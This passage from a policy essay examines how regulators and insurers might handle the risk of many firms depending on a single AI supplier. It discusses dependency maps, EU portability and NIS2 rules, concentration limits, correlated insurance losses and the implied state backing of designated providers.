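A dependency map is the cheapest first step, but it has to include suppliers' own suppliers. Anthropic's customers could list Anthropic as a supplier and still not know that it rents computers from SpaceXAI. A complete map would also be useful to an attacker, so authorities have to protect it.

Portability rules make it easier for customers to take their data and software elsewhere. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch, normally after at most two months' notice and a 30-day transition. The right covers freight companies as well as banks. It would help a firm whose provider was going out of business, but switching takes too long to help a dispatcher whose system has just frozen. Customers may also find that the prompts they export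 don't work well with another model.

A limit on concentration could resemble the rule that stops an EU bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower. No equivalent applies to the share of a bank's work that depends on one AI model. The design of such a limit would matter, because firms can face different risks even when their suppliers' market shares are the same. Suppose two freight schedulers each handle half of all bookings. If each serves a separate group of 100 firms and one fails, its 100 firms stop completely. If all 200 firms divide their work between the two, a failure interrupts every firm, but each still has a working scheduler and can send its medicines first. The second arrangement is usually better for urgent goods, provided the schedulers don't share a cloud, but every firm has to pay for two sets of connections and tests.

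Governments can also keep their own computers for emergencies. Essential work may need little computing. In the earlier freight example, seven of the hypothetical laptops, each making 72 assignments an hour, could handle all 500 urgent bookings. The government would still need a tested model, current data on trucks and warehouses, and permission to send them orders. Replacing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would take far more chips, and no government is likely to leave that many idle. Public capacity would also create a new shared dependency if every hospital and food warehouse relied on the same government data centre.

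None of these instruments deals well with silent failures. A regulator could require firms to test how much their models' errors overlap, or to pool records of small mistakes as described above. Both requirements would be harder to enforce than a backup drill, because firms would first have to agree on which decisions were wrong.

### Why insurers struggle with losses that arrive together

Insurance works well when only a few customers have losses in any given year. In an invented example, an insurer covers the freight scheduler's 200 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer would pay an average of $2 million a year.

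If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay more than $7 million only about once in 1,000 years. But if every loss comes from the scheduler's failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other. The average annual payout is still $2 million, but the insurer needs $200 million in reserve instead of $7 million. If investors want an annual return of 8% on the reserve, the annual premium rises from about $13,000 per customer to $90,000, although each customer's average annual loss is still $10,000.

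A large insurer can do better than this by using the same reserve for unrelated disasters, such as a Florida hurricane and a failure of the scheduler, because the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. This works less well if an AI failure produces claims for spoiled cargo, lost profits and professional negligence all at once. Insurers often respond by limiting the total they will pay or excluding failures of widely shared infrastructure. Customers may then be covered for a failure that affects only them, but not for one that affects everybody.

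Insurance may cover only a small part of the losses from an outage. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Many policies also start paying only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. Most of the ChatGPT disruptions that OpenAI explained in 2026 were much shorter than that.

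Silent failures are even harder to insure. An outage has a start and an end, but if a model gradually gets worse at assigning trucks, the insurer and the customer may disagree about when the loss began or whether there was a fault.

Governments can take on the largest losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. That makes insurance available, but taxpayers then carry part of the risk, and firms have less reason to reduce it. A government could require firms to have a tested fallback before it covers them. Private insurers can already encourage this by charging lower premiums to firms that have one, which rewards resilience every year instead of only when a supplier fails. However, even generous insurance payouts will not keep supplies such as insulin reaching hospitals during an outage.

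### Beyond finance and across borders

Neither the UK's regime nor DORA would cover the freight scheduler unless it also provided important services to financial firms. The scheduler's failure could empty pharmacies without threatening banks. The EU's wider cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires many ports, shipping companies, hospitals and food businesses to manage risks from suppliers and plan for disruptions. It also covers cloud companies. But it selects firms mainly by industry and size, so it could miss a small software company that becomes a sole point of failure because many others act on its decisions.

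A health or transport ministry could copy the approach financial regulators use. It would need a different test for designation, because the financial test considers confidence in markets, which has little to do with the harm a late delivery does to patients. It would also need staff who understand the industry and how one firm's failure spreads to others. Central banks have experience of studying this, but a food regulator may have worked mostly on checking that meat is safe to eat.

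Even within finance, the authorities oversee resilience without forcing firms to use different suppliers. Amazon could pass every test while most British banks remained on its cloud. The rules also allow every bank to write an exit plan that moves its work to Microsoft, although the banks would then share a new dependency and might overwhelm Microsoft if they all moved at once. Regulators have reason to be cautious about ordering diversity, because a bank forced to use a weaker second provider may suffer more outages in total. They could first require the banks to test their plans together, which would reveal any reliance on the same backup before regulators had to decide whether to impose a limit.

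National borders are a harder limit. Bailey warned the G20 that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*), but regulators' legal powers mostly stop at them. Even if the UK had already designated Anthropic, UK regulators could not have kept Fable 5 available when the US government restricted it from 12 to 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). They could have required British banks to prepare for losing it, which would have been more useful than a power they could not enforce in the US.

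UK and EU authorities have agreed to share information and coordinate their oversight, but neither they nor any international body can order an American developer to keep spare capacity for customers in Brazil. Countries can create such a power, as the N−1 rule for electricity shows. It binds grid operators throughout the EU because member states gave the EU authority to make common law. The countries that host the leading AI developers haven't given anyone similar authority, and a government that regards AI as a strategic advantage has little reason to do so.

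### Cost, large incumbents and implied state backing

The simplest objection to requiring more resilience is that customers will pay for it, and this is a good argument against requiring the same backup everywhere. Suppose all 200 of the scheduler's customers had to buy the backup from the earlier example, which costs $100,000 a year and prevents 78 hours of downtime. Forty of them carry food and medicines, and an hour of downtime costs each of these firms and its partners $1,500, so each backup saves $17,000 a year more than it costs. For each of the other 160, which carry gravel and similar cargo, an hour of downtime costs only $400, so the backup costs $68,800 a year more than it saves.

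With these invented figures, requiring a backup at the 40 firms gains $680,000 a year, while requiring it at all 200 loses about $10.3 million. A rule should therefore apply to functions that people can't wait for. Those functions may need a rule because firms don't count their partners' losses when they decide what to buy.

Regulation can also favour large companies, which already have lawyers and testing departments. Designation spares smaller suppliers the direct cost, because the UK and the EU designate only the biggest. But banks may come to treat designation as a mark of quality, even though the Treasury insists it isn't one. DORA's contract and exit rules are a bigger burden for small suppliers, because a bank must apply them to a start-up that supports a critical function, just as it does to Microsoft. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting one shared test report from a supplier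 instead of letting 50 banks each demand their own.

The objection about state backing is harder to answer. When a government publicly names a company as critical, lenders may conclude that the government would never let it fail and may lend to it at lower rates. The company's managers may then take bigger risks. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that concentrated AI suppliers could increase "too-big-to-fail externalities", meaning costs to others from a company that the state feels obliged to rescue.

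The FCA emphasises that designation is different from authorisation and that its oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Neither point settles whether the government would rescue a designated company. A better reply is that if every bank needed the same AI model, ministers would face pressure to save its developer even if it had never been designated. Tested substitutes weaken that pressure, because ministers can let a company fail if its customers can move elsewhere.

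A government can also protect a service without protecting the company's owners. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, the government paid for an administrator to keep supplying its more than 1.5 million customers but did not rescue the shareholders. This would be harder with an AI developer. Bulb's administrator could buy electricity on the open market, but an AI developer's administrator would need the owner of the rented data centre, who might be a competitor, to keep the machines available.
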